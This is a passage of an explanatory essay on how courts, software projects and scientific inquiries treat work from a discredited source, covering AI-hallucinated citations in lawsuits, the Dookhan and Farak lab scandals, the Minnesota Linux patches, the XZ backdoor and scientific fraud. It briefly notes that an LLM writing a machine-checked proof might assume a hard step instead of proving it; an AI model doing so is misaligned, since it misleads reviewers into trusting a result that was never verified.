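A federal court in Tacoma went further in 2026, in *LeDoux v. Outliers*. An Army nurse claimed that supplements sold to improve thinking were contaminated with amphetamines and had caused a positive drug test and a court-martial. According to Kim (2026), a Dechert lawyer writing for a defence lawyers' blog, the defendants checked the filings by the nurse's lawyer and found that one quoted words that do not appear in the state statute. Others contained more than a dozen invented quotations from expert evidence and cited nonexistent cases. The court counted dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings.

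Two of the nurse's expert reports also cited the same nonexistent or misattributed articles. Two independent experts are unlikely to invent the same article, so the shared errors suggested a shared author. The court thought the lawyer might have been so involved in the drafting that she had jeopardised the experts' independence. According to *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, she eventually conceded a role in preparing the reports. She said the false citations came from two AI tools she did not understand how to use. Where the two reports agreed, a reader should therefore have treated them as closer to one report than two.

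In July the court fined the lawyer $3,000 and required her to certify in every later filing that she had verified all the citations herself. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) adds that she had done little about the errors when the other side first pointed them out, and that a "corrected" filing still contained some of them.

On 18 August the court excluded another of the nurse's experts, whose report had several hallucinated citations, and repeated Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. Without that expert, the nurse did not have enough evidence to go to trial. The court dismissed her claims with prejudice, so she cannot bring them again.

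The phrase matters more in this ruling than it did in Minnesota. Provinzino was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. Evidence rules are looser at that stage, and the judge weighs the credibility of the witnesses. She expressly declined to apply the full test for experts. The Tacoma court applied that test, Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. An invented citation is strong evidence against a method that consists of reading the literature, but weaker evidence against a laboratory analysis by the same person. A jury would normally decide how far to believe an expert who passes the test.

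The plaintiff's loss also does not mean that the supplements were clean. A court that discards her evidence has to rule against her whatever the truth is, because she has the burden of proof. Most readers of a report have no such default, so discarding it leaves them with only what they knew before they read it.

### From one paragraph to the whole case

Courts have several milder options. One is to strike the bad passage without allowing a replacement. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a disagreement in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, over how large a sample of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic should produce. A citation in the declaration of Anthropic's expert linked to a real article but gave the wrong title and authors, after one of the company's lawyers had asked Claude to format the reference. Willkie's *How Unchecked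 AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) reports that the court struck only the paragraph with the bad citation, but said the incident undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

The difference from Hancock's case makes sense as a judgement of reliability. A garbled reference to a real article is evidence of careless formatting, but a sentence that cites a nonexistent article has no source. The formatting error is therefore weaker evidence about how the expert handled everything else.

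Sometimes a party withdraws evidence before the judge rules on it, which leaves the judge nothing to exclude. Mealey's Daubert (2025) describes a plaintiff in Utah who withdrew an expert's report after learning that the expert's use of AI had produced fabricated quotations, citations and references to regulations.

Courts can also sanction the lawyers. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from an Alabama prisoner's lawsuit, *Johnson v. Dunn*, over invented citations in two motions. She thought fines were not deterring anyone. The table compares the main cases.

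| Case | What was false | What the court did | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025) | Title and authors of one real article | Struck one paragraph | The rest of the declaration, with less credibility |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) | Two invented articles and one set of authors | Excluded the witness's declaration | The other expert's declaration |
| *LeDoux v. Outliers* (2026) | Several references in an expert's report | Excluded the expert and dismissed the case | None of the plaintiff's claims |
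| *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024) | Almost all the citations in a brief | Struck the whole brief | None of the brief |
| *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) | Two invented cases, plus false quotations and descriptions of real ones | Fined and suspended two lawyers | The clients' petition |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Citations in two motions | Removed three lawyers | The client's defence, with other lawyers |

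*LNU* separates the lawyers' conduct from the merits more clearly than any of the other cases. The clients were seeking asylum, and an immigration judge had disbelieved them. The Ninth Circuit granted their petition in November 2025, even though their opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, because judges can read the real law and the record for themselves. Seven months later, the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months.

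Most of that punishment was for what the lawyers did after someone noticed. They blamed typing errors, and one told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that somebody might have. The firm's unlicensed brief writers had found the cases, and no licensed lawyer had read them. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an early and honest admission might have led to lighter sanctions.

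The lawyers also argued that other cases supported the same points, and that the points were not decisive anyway. The court rejected both arguments as irrelevant, since every claim in a brief needs a real authority, however minor the claim. That is reasonable for a sanction, which has to give lawyers a reason to check everything. It would be a poor guide for a reader deciding whether to believe a conclusion, because both arguments matter a great deal to that decision.

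A court that would change its mind if given verified replacements is worried about reliability, while one that would refuse them anyway is mainly concerned with deterrence or deadlines. The Ninth Circuit punished both invented cases and gross misdescriptions of real ones, but it wrote that misdescriptions may prove more dangerous to the profession in the long run, because finding them often requires close reading. It cited 2024 tests in which AI research tools from two large legal publishers hallucinated in 17% and 33% of their answers, counting such misdescriptions as hallucinations.

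### Missing studies where the law required proof

In August 2026 a judge in Washington, D.C., considered doubtful citations in a government document. Congress funds a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy, and three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". In June the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced new conditions for the grants, including a requirement that every recipient teach "body literacy", which the department described as an understanding of how a healthy body works.

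In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dealt in a single sentence with the studies that HHS cited on body literacy. He wrote that they appear either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He quoted a declaration describing problems with five of the seven articles. Two seemed to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals.

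Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis on an accountability journalism site, identifies the person who checked the articles as one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. It also reports that the real articles did not support HHS's claims. For a point about adolescents' decisions, HHS had cited an article about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners.

Crosscheck argues that the bad citations were not random sloppiness, because they appeared exactly where the law demanded evidence and none was available. Random sloppiness is hard to rule out, because the declaration refers to seven cited articles in all, and if the notices cited no other studies, bad references could not have appeared anywhere else. Still, there is reason to expect invented references where evidence is scarce. LLMs describe well-known papers more accurately than obscure ones, and an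 LLM asked for studies on a subject that has hardly any will find few real ones. HHS itself acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy.

Cooper inferred that the citations looked like an LLM's work, but he did not find that anyone at HHS had used one, and his ruling did not depend on it. HHS lost mainly for other reasons, which would have remained even if all seven footnotes had been correct. He found that the conditions were probably too vague, that the department had ignored evidence against teaching only abstinence, and that it had not explained why every recipient should adopt the new approach.

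The case is nonetheless a good example of an essential claim. Without the doubtful studies, the requirement to teach body literacy has almost no support, and the statute requires proof for most of the money. The agency also cannot easily repair the gap, because a court reviewing its decision considers only the reasons it gave at the time. Cooper refused for this reason to consider a milder reading of the conditions that the government's lawyers offered at the hearing. In effect, the agency loses the bad support and can replace it only by making its decision again.

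In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) blocked the new policy until a final ruling but did not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to do so.

### Thousands of cases from one laboratory

Each of these courts was judging a single document or witness, but Massachusetts had to decide what to do with tens of thousands of drug convictions after discovering that two state chemists could not be trusted.

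Annie Dookhan worked at a laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. She grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them and reported that she had tested them all. She also added drugs to some samples that had tested negative so that they would test positive. She pleaded guilty in 2013.

Most of her certificates were probably correct, since most powder that police seize in drug arrests is a drug. Suppose that 2% of 20,000 certificates were wrong. Claim-level trust would be 98%, but 400 people would have convictions that depended on a false result, and nobody would know which 400. Each conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a low average error rate is not enough.

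Retesting would not have solved the problem. Many samples no longer existed, and retesting could not detect cocaine that Dookhan had added, because the sample would simply test positive again.

The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, at first kept case-by-case proof but made it easier. In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), it held that defendants whose certificates Dookhan had signed did not have to prove misconduct in their own cases. The court would conclusively presume it, because even Dookhan could not say which samples she had really tested. Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so if they had known about her misconduct.

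Few defendants came forward. By 2017 more than 20,000 still had convictions that relied on her work, and the state did not have enough defence lawyers to argue each case. Civil liberties lawyers asked the court to deal with all the cases at once. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney* (2017), the court refused to dismiss them all, which it considered too drastic, but gave prosecutors 90 days to list the convictions they would not or could not prove again without her work. Defendants in the remaining cases would get a clear notice and a lawyer. The prosecutors gave up 21,587 cases, which the court dismissed in April 2017, and kept a few hundred.

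This procedure moved the burden of checking to the side that wanted to rely on the evidence, which changed the result far more than any new discovery about Dookhan. A reader can do something similar by asking a suspect report's author which claims they are prepared to prove again from the sources, and ignoring the rest.

Sonja Farak, a chemist at a laboratory in Amherst, used drugs at work for most of the time between 2004 and her arrest in January 2013. She took them from police samples and from the laboratory's *standards*, the known substances that chemists compare samples with. The Supreme Judicial Court at first would not treat her cases like Dookhan's, because in 2015 the state still had not properly investigated how long her misconduct had lasted. By spring 2018, prosecutors had agreed to the dismissal of more than 7,500 cases.

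In October 2018 the court went further and ordered dismissal for three groups of convictions:

- those that relied on a certificate Farak had signed
- those for methamphetamine that the laboratory had tested at any time while she worked there
- those for any drug that the laboratory had tested from the start of 2009 until she left, whoever signed the certificate

The last two groups included work by chemists who had done nothing wrong. The court distrusted their results because they depended on standards that Farak had been consuming or samples that she could reach. It set the limits by date and drug, based on what she had probably affected, and did not discard all of the laboratory's work.

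The Supreme Judicial Court dismissed the cases only partly because Farak's results were unreliable. A lower-court judge had found that two former state prosecutors withheld evidence of how long Farak had been using drugs and deceived the court. The Supreme Judicial Court wanted a remedy strong enough to discourage such misconduct, so the number of dismissed cases can't be used to estimate how many results were false.

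### Records of custody, and evidence from illegal searches

A *chain of custody* is a record of everyone who held a piece of evidence between its seizure and the trial. It helps to show, for example, that the powder in court is the powder taken from the defendant's pocket. To admit an item, a judge usually needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party offering it says it is. A gap in the record generally weakens the evidence but does not exclude it.

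Dookhan first got into trouble in 2011, when her managers learned that she had taken about 90 samples from the evidence room without signing for them. But even a perfect custody log would have shown only that a sample had been on her bench, not that she had tested it. Similarly, an edit history can show that an author opened a paragraph, but not that the author checked it.

Courts may also exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search, even when everyone knows it is accurate. American courts exclude illegally seized heroin, for example, mainly to discourage police from breaking the rules. They also exclude what police find as a result of the search, which lawyers call the *fruit of the poisonous tree*, but they usually admit evidence that police also obtained from an independent source. This resembles the dependency rule, except that illegality spreads instead of unreliability.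 Because the exclusion does not depend on whether the evidence is true, it would be a mistake to apply the phrase to a report with a fabricated reference and conclude that the other claims are false.

### A proposed rule for AI output

When an expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires the expert to show that the tool is reliable. The rules leave a gap when no expert is involved. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No federal rule of evidence squarely prevents this testimony.

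Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine output. The committee of judges and lawyers responsible for the rule published a version covering "machine-generated" evidence in August 2025, and many people objected that the term was too broad. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft limited to AI. A party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

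Under the draft, a court would mostly evaluate the generator, considering whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and whether someone could reproduce its output. The court would be looking for a base rate for the relevant kind of claim. But a base rate is an average, and the committee worried that nobody can cross-examine an AI system about a particular answer. The proposed note suggests warning juries not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it.

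The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party who calls a video fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the other side have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic. The draft note mentions the *liar's dividend*, the advantage dishonest people gain when the existence of fakes makes people doubt genuine evidence. Existing rules let judges stop a lawyer from telling a jury that it cannot believe anything it sees, unless the lawyer has some evidence about the item in question.

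Neither draft is close to becoming law. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised Rule 707 for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October to consider whether either rule is needed. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

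## How software projects treat code from an unreliable source

Software projects usually keep every version of their code and a record of who submitted each change, so if they stop trusting someone, they can find that person's earlier work and check it again. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, did this in 2021 with 435 changes linked to the University of Minnesota. By contrast, Massachusetts could not retest many of Annie Dookhan's samples because they no longer existed.

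### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, two University of Minnesota researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether the Linux kernel's reviewers would notice patches (proposed changes to a program) that quietly introduced security holes. They sent five patches under false identities. According to a report by the news site LWN, quoted in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, one was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another was valid because the researchers had botched the bug they meant to plant. The other three contained real bugs. The maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, rejected all three, though not always because of the bugs.

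In April 2021 another developer at the university sent the kernel some poor patches from an experimental bug-finding tool. Maintainers suspected that the experiment was still going on. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, banned the whole university. On 21 April, Kroah-Hartman (2021) posted changes that would undo 190 of its commits and listed another 68 for manual review. He wanted maintainers to reject future patches from the university unless the sender could prove that a fix was valid, though he questioned whether checking the proof was worth the time.

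He could not undo some of the 68 because other developers had already reverted or corrected them. He called this "Proof that these submissions were almost universally wrong". But commits that someone has already corrected were picked out for being faulty, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The researchers said in an open letter that all 190 patches had been correct, as far as they could tell. Phoronix quoted the letter in *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*.

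Other kernel developers objected within a day. Al Viro (2021) said the advice against checking was nonsense, and asked what a maintainer should do if someone from the university posted an analysis of a real bug. Doug Ledford considered the 190 patches collateral damage, since the deceptive ones had come from other addresses. Theodore Ts'o (2021) replied that the reversions were going through normal review, and that reviewers were asking to keep quite a few of the original patches. Sudip Mukherjee (2021) had already counted 24 such requests.

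Reverting a sound fix also does more damage than deleting a sound sentence from a report, because it brings back the bug. LWN found that almost all the university's patches dealt with real, if obscure, problems. So the kernel developers ended up checking each commit before removing it, and Kroah-Hartman dropped a reversion whenever the original patch was valid.

On 5 May the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results of a wider search of all the accepted commits it could link to the researchers. The table uses the counts that Tom's Hardware gave in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*.

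| Result of the re-review | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Faulty and still in need of a fix | 39 | 9.0% |
| Faulty, but later commits had fixed them | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |

Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* reports that the board found accidental errors but no malicious commits among the 435. Including the commits that others had already fixed, 64 of the 435 were faulty, or about 15%. Reverting all 435 would have removed about nine correct commits for each one that still needed fixing.

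The board re-reviewed only these commits, so there is no matching error rate for ordinary kernel patches. The share of ordinary commits that later need a fix is a fairer comparison with 5.7%, the share of these commits that other developers had fixed before anyone was suspicious. The 15% also includes faults found in the re-review, and most ordinary commits never get a second close look. The re-review more than doubled the number of known faults, and re-reviewing 435 commits from a respected company might have had a similar effect.

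The work took about two weeks and many developers. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 whom the board thanked, about one for every five commits. Sharma reported in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that Kroah-Hartman's final set of changes reverted 37 of the university's patches and added correct fixes for the same problems.

The search depended on knowing the group's email addresses, and it missed one. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota also identified a visiting student's Gmail account, which had sent four more patches, none of them accepted into the kernel.

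The results were mostly good, but the board did not think they were enough to restore trust. It asked the university to have an experienced developer review patches before sending them, and warned of "a chilly reception" until then. This was a reasonable response to both problems, since the April patches were careless rather than deceptive. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the board, agreed with a critic that Kroah-Hartman's announcements should have separated intentional flaws from accidental ones. The affair also reduced trust in people with no connection to Minnesota. Guenter Roeck (2021), another maintainer, wrote that it had made him much less inclined to accept minor fixes from strangers.

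### A trusted maintainer with a back door

The Minnesota researchers planned to publish what they had done. One LWN commenter pointed out that a real attacker wouldn't, so the maintainers would probably never notice the attack. In 2024, maintainers came very close to missing a real one.

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many other programs depend on. An account named Jia Tan began sending small improvements to the project in October 2021. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone since 2009, and other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to accept more help. Jia Tan gradually took over releases and much of the routine work. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a *backdoor* that would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it on 28 March because remote logins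 were using too much processing power. By then it had reached only test versions of some Linux systems and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a Linux system that updates continuously, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

Collin then had to decide which of Jia Tan's changes to keep. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes a review of almost three years of commits, which confirmed that eight were malicious. Collin's notes on the project's website, Tukaani, record the decisions month by month. He marked most commits as OK, often after small corrections. He kept some additions that he considered useless but technically sound. Where Jia Tan had moved the same code around several times, Collin judged only the final version.

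One piece of sabotage was a full stop at the start of a line, which disabled a security feature. Collin removed that, the backdoor files and all support for the *ifunc* feature, which the backdoor had used to replace a function in the login program. The ifunc code included some of his own commits, and some of the rest may have been a genuine improvement by someone else. He therefore chose what to remove by whether the backdoor depended on it and whether it was worth maintaining, not just by who had written it.

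The release archives needed a separate check because the instructions that activated the backdoor were only in them, not in the project's public history. Jia Tan had hidden the backdoor's main code in files that looked like test data. Collin compared Jia Tan's earlier archives with the public history and found nothing malicious in them. The clean release came out on 29 May, two months after the discovery.

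Linux distributors could not wait for this. Debian's *stable changelog* records a return to version 5.4.5 on 28 March. Jia Tan had made and signed that release too, though it turned out to be clean. Some people discussed going back much further, and a post in *PSA*, a discussion among users of the Julia programming language, identified 5.2.5 as a version with no commits from Jia Tan's account. Returning to it would have given more protection against Jia Tan but lost years of other people's fixes.

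Suspicion also spread to other projects. Jia Tan had made a change to libarchive, another compression library, that stopped it filtering control characters out of error messages. Tavis (2024) thought the change seemed minor but a bit suspicious in hindsight, and reported that libarchive had reverted it. When a doubtful change is small and easy to replace, reverting it is more sensible than trying to work out the contributor's motive.

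*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. Eight malicious commits would be less than 2% of them, far below the share of faulty commits from Minnesota. Yet those eight could have compromised a huge number of servers. A random check of 30 of 500 patches would have missed all eight about 61% of the time.

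Jia Tan's good patches should not have earned much trust either. In the two-state model, clean checks restore trust only because careless authors get fewer claims right. An attacker who wants to become a maintainer will send good patches on purpose, so an attacker is as likely as an honest volunteer to produce a long run of them.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some participants at an industry meeting now assume any commit could be malicious, whoever wrote it. Participants at a government meeting instead stressed knowing who had developed and supplied the software (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). The first approach is safer against someone like Jia Tan, but it takes a lot of reviewing, and most projects do not have 85 reviewers.

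### What records of origin can prove

Re-reviews like these rely on *version control*, usually a program called Git. Git gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file, when, and under whose name.

The author name on a commit is only what someone entered. Collin found a commit in his name that had aroused suspicion because of its unexpected time zone. Jia Tan had made it in Collin's name by agreement, since Collin had written much of it. Another commit, in Jia Tan's name, contained a file that Collin had written almost entirely. A rule that removed every line under Jia Tan's name would have missed the first commit and deleted Collin's file in the second.

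Developers can sign commits and releases cryptographically, but a valid signature shows only that someone with a particular key signed the content, as Optimized by Otto explains in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* Readers have to establish separately whose key it is. Doing so would not have helped with the XZ backdoor, because the key really was Jia Tan's. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two signatures out of three, from people such as the maintainer, a distributor and an outside auditor. Jia Tan would then have had to steal a second key or get the release past another signer's inspection. The requirement protects against this kind of attack only if the second signer actually inspects the release.

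Most people install compiled programs, which a computer can run directly, rather than the source code that programmers write. Several tools record what happens in between:

- **in-toto** lets a project specify who may carry out each step of making a release. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, so a file that someone swaps between two steps no longer matches.
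- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for such records. At its first build level, a record states how a file was built and from what. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record, and at the third the service also protects the signing key and keeps builds from interfering with each other.
- **A software bill of materials (SBOM)** lists the components in a product and their versions.
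- **Reproducible builds** let several people compile the same source separately and compare the results. If every bit matches, the compiled program came from that source, assuming their tools were sound.

XZ is a useful test of all of them.

| Tool | What it attests | What it would have shown about XZ 5.6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Git history | Who is on record as last changing each line | The disguised test files, but not the instructions that activated them |
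| in-toto | That the authorised people performed each step on the expected files | Nothing wrong, unless the project required the archive to match Git |
| SLSA record | Which system built a file, and from what source | A warning only if users had insisted on an archive built automatically from Git |
| SBOM | Which components a product contains | Which products to fix after the discovery |
| Reproducible build | That a compiled program matches its source | A perfect match, if everyone started from the same bad archive |

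The list of components would have been most useful after the discovery. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using XZ. The other tools could have exposed the difference between the archive and the public history, but release archives often contain extra files for harmless reasons, so someone would still have had to examine it. If Jia Tan had put the whole backdoor in Git, every record could have been accurate. An accurate record of origin lets people find and recheck a source's work, but it is not evidence that the work is correct.

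### A compiler that hides its own changes

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that reading all of a program's source code may not be enough to establish that the program is safe to trust. A *compiler*, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, is usually compiled with an earlier version of itself.

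Thompson first altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see this. So he also made the compiler recognise when it was compiling a new compiler and insert both alterations into the result. He could then compile this version once and delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who used the altered compiler to compile the clean compiler source would get another altered compiler. That compiler would still add the password to the login program, even though the login program's source was also clean.

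`git blame` can't find Thompson's change, because no line of the current source contains it. A reproducible build may not find it either, because the results will match if everyone uses the same altered compiler. The compiler can affect everything it compiles, just as the LLM in the streetlight example could affect all the figures because it copied every one.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for hidden changes in a compiler, called *diverse double-compiling*. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the source accurately represents the suspect compiler and the builds are reproducible, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Any difference needs explaining. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, but it must not contain the same hidden change. The test therefore depends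 on the two compilers being independent, just as having two people check a report depends on their working independently.

### Labels and bans for AI-written code

Projects that accept AI-written code can anticipate a version of the Minnesota problem, since they may later learn that a model makes a particular kind of mistake. Under the Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line to a patch, naming the AI tool and model version. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and that person must review the code and take responsibility for it.

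These labels would let maintainers search for every disclosed commit from a faulty model, much as they searched for Minnesota addresses. But a label covers a whole patch, so it doesn't show which lines the model wrote, and a contributor can leave it out.

NetBSD, another free operating system, is much stricter. Under its commit guidelines, code from an LLM is presumed "tainted", and developers may not add it without written approval from the project's core team. The concern is licensing, because an LLM may reproduce code from its training data that NetBSD has no right to distribute under its own licence. The rule therefore covers even a flawless function from an LLM, but not a buggy one that a developer wrote from scratch. Testing the LLM's function would not remove the taint, because tests can't establish who owns the code. NetBSD's policy is therefore no guide to how far a reader should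 lower trust in the accuracy of an AI-assisted document.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some claims can be checked without trusting the author at all. A *machine-checked proof* is detailed enough for a program to verify every step. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whether the proof was written by a careful mathematician, Jia Tan or an unreliable LLM. Even if an LLM fails a thousand times before it finds a proof, those failures are no reason to doubt the one that passes.

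Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. One example in Anthropic's write-up, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, is a library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

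Such a proof would be a far stronger result than a clean spot check, which leaves the unchecked inputs uncertain. But it would be quite narrow. The library could still return wrong answers without crashing, and the proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

A reader therefore has to check that the stated property is the one they care about. Suppose an LLM writes a sorting program and proves that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that property, so the statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. If an LLM wrote the statement as well as the proof, a person should read the statement closely, even if they never read the proof.

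People also have to place some trust in the checker. Designers usually keep its core small so that experts can examine it, and people can run important proofs through a second checker written by someone else. Reviewers should also look at a proof's assumptions, because proof languages generally allow an author to assume a fact without proving it. An LLM that can't prove a difficult step might assume it instead.

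Bugs can also come from outside the proof, such as from the compiler, the chip or any unverified code that uses the library. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the proved parts, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. This is good evidence that proofs work and that people who rely on one should spend their remaining effort checking what it assumes or doesn't cover.

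Very little of an ordinary report can be proved in this way. For the streetlights, a proof could show that the project pays for itself within five years if the figures for electricity use, price, savings and cost are right and there are no other costs. Someone would still have to read the meters and find the engineer's memo about the poles.

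## How science and drug regulators treat data from a discredited source

The Linux developers could recheck the Minnesota commits because they had all the code. Investigators who catch a scientist inventing data often have only the published papers, since the scientist may have lost the original records or never had any. They must still decide what to do with the scientist's other work.

### Inquiries into whole careers

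In 2011 young whistleblowers exposed Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, for making up data. Three committees, one for each university where he had worked, then examined all 137 of his publications. In a letter about the results, Willem Levelt and the chairs of the other two committees counted 55 fraudulent papers and another 10 with serious evidence of fraud. (The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) puts the second number at 11.) The committees did not find fraud in the other 72 or so, but a majority of his publications had other faults, such as selective use of data to confirm a hypothesis.

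An inquiry by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists found that Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011 (Dyer, 2012, *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*, *BMJ*). The inquiry concluded that 126 of them were complete inventions, and compared his work to a novel. Popular Science's *Japanese Anesthesiologist Completely Faked 172 Papers* (2012) adds that the investigators could confirm only three papers as legitimate and could not decide about 37. Nautilus gives slightly different counts, but agrees that only three of the 212 papers examined were confirmed as legitimate.

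According to *Boldt*, an account in a *BMJ* group journal, editors of 16 journals retracted 89 articles by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, mostly because he had no ethics approval for the studies. His former employer, Ludwigshafen Hospital, set up a committee that spent about 18 months on 91 articles. The hospital's *Hospital Presents Results of Final Report* (2012) reports false data in at least 10 of them. For the large majority, the study files were missing or incomplete. A few weeks earlier, Popular Science had written that Boldt fabricated 90 papers, many more than the committee could establish. An inquiry at Giessen University later found manipulated data in some of his older work, including a 1991 article whose retraction notice appears in Retraction Watch's *Three more retractions for former record-holder Boldt, maybe more to come* (2015).

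| Author | Works examined | Fraudulent or false | Doubtful or undecidable | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapel | 137 | 55 (40%) | 10 | 72 with no finding of fraud |
| Fujii | 212 | 172 (81%) | 37 | 3 sound |
| Boldt | 91 | At least 10 (11%) | Many, for lack of records | No published count of sound papers |

Whether the undecidable papers should stand depends on who bears the burden of proof. Of Fujii's 212 papers, 40 stand if critics must prove each one false, but only three do if defenders must prove each one sound. The same is true of most of Boldt's articles, and further statistical work on the published versions is unlikely to settle the matter.

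Suspicion also spread to co-authors. The anaesthesiologists' society examined about 40 papers by Yuhji Saitoh, who had often worked with Fujii, and Retraction Watch (2017) reported that the society found clear ethics violations in ten. Saitoh's work with Fujii was a good reason to examine his papers, but it would not have justified discarding them all. Some of Fujii's other listed co-authors had never heard from him, because he had forged their signatures.

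In a later case, Leiden University investigated only part of a psychologist's work and kept the titles of fifteen fraudulent publications secret. When Mare, the university's newspaper, asked Levelt about the case, he argued for examining all of the psychologist's work. Without a full inquiry, he wrote, the author's valid papers stay suspect and lose their value to science, while the other fraudulent ones stay in circulation. He conceded that it is slow and expensive.

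Finding the bad data was also easier in Stapel's case than it would have been at Leiden. Chris Klaassen, a statistician on one of the Stapel committees, had developed a method that detects invented results from the published numbers. It works because people are bad at making up data and produce results that are too good to be true. Klaassen told Mare that the problem at Leiden was unwanted data left out without mention. An omission is as hard to find here as in the streetlight report, because the papers themselves are unlikely to show it. Someone would have to compare each paper with its original data, if they still exist.

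### Why these rates are a poor guide to careless AI use

It would be tempting to take 40% or 81% as the share of false claims to expect once a reader finds one invented reference. But the three inquiries cover only people who were already under heavy suspicion. Suppose 90% of the authors who have published something false have two false papers in a hundred, and the other 10% have fifty in a hundred. If universities investigate a whole career only after three false papers have come to light, they will never investigate the first group. Their inquiries will find that half of each author's work is false, although the average among all these authors is

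0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

Smaller inquiries are selective in a similar way. In July 2025 the German research funder DFG (2025) reported objective errors, mainly duplicated or altered images, in eight of eleven papers by one researcher. The committee was investigating allegations about those papers, so the proportion mostly reflects how accurate the allegations were.

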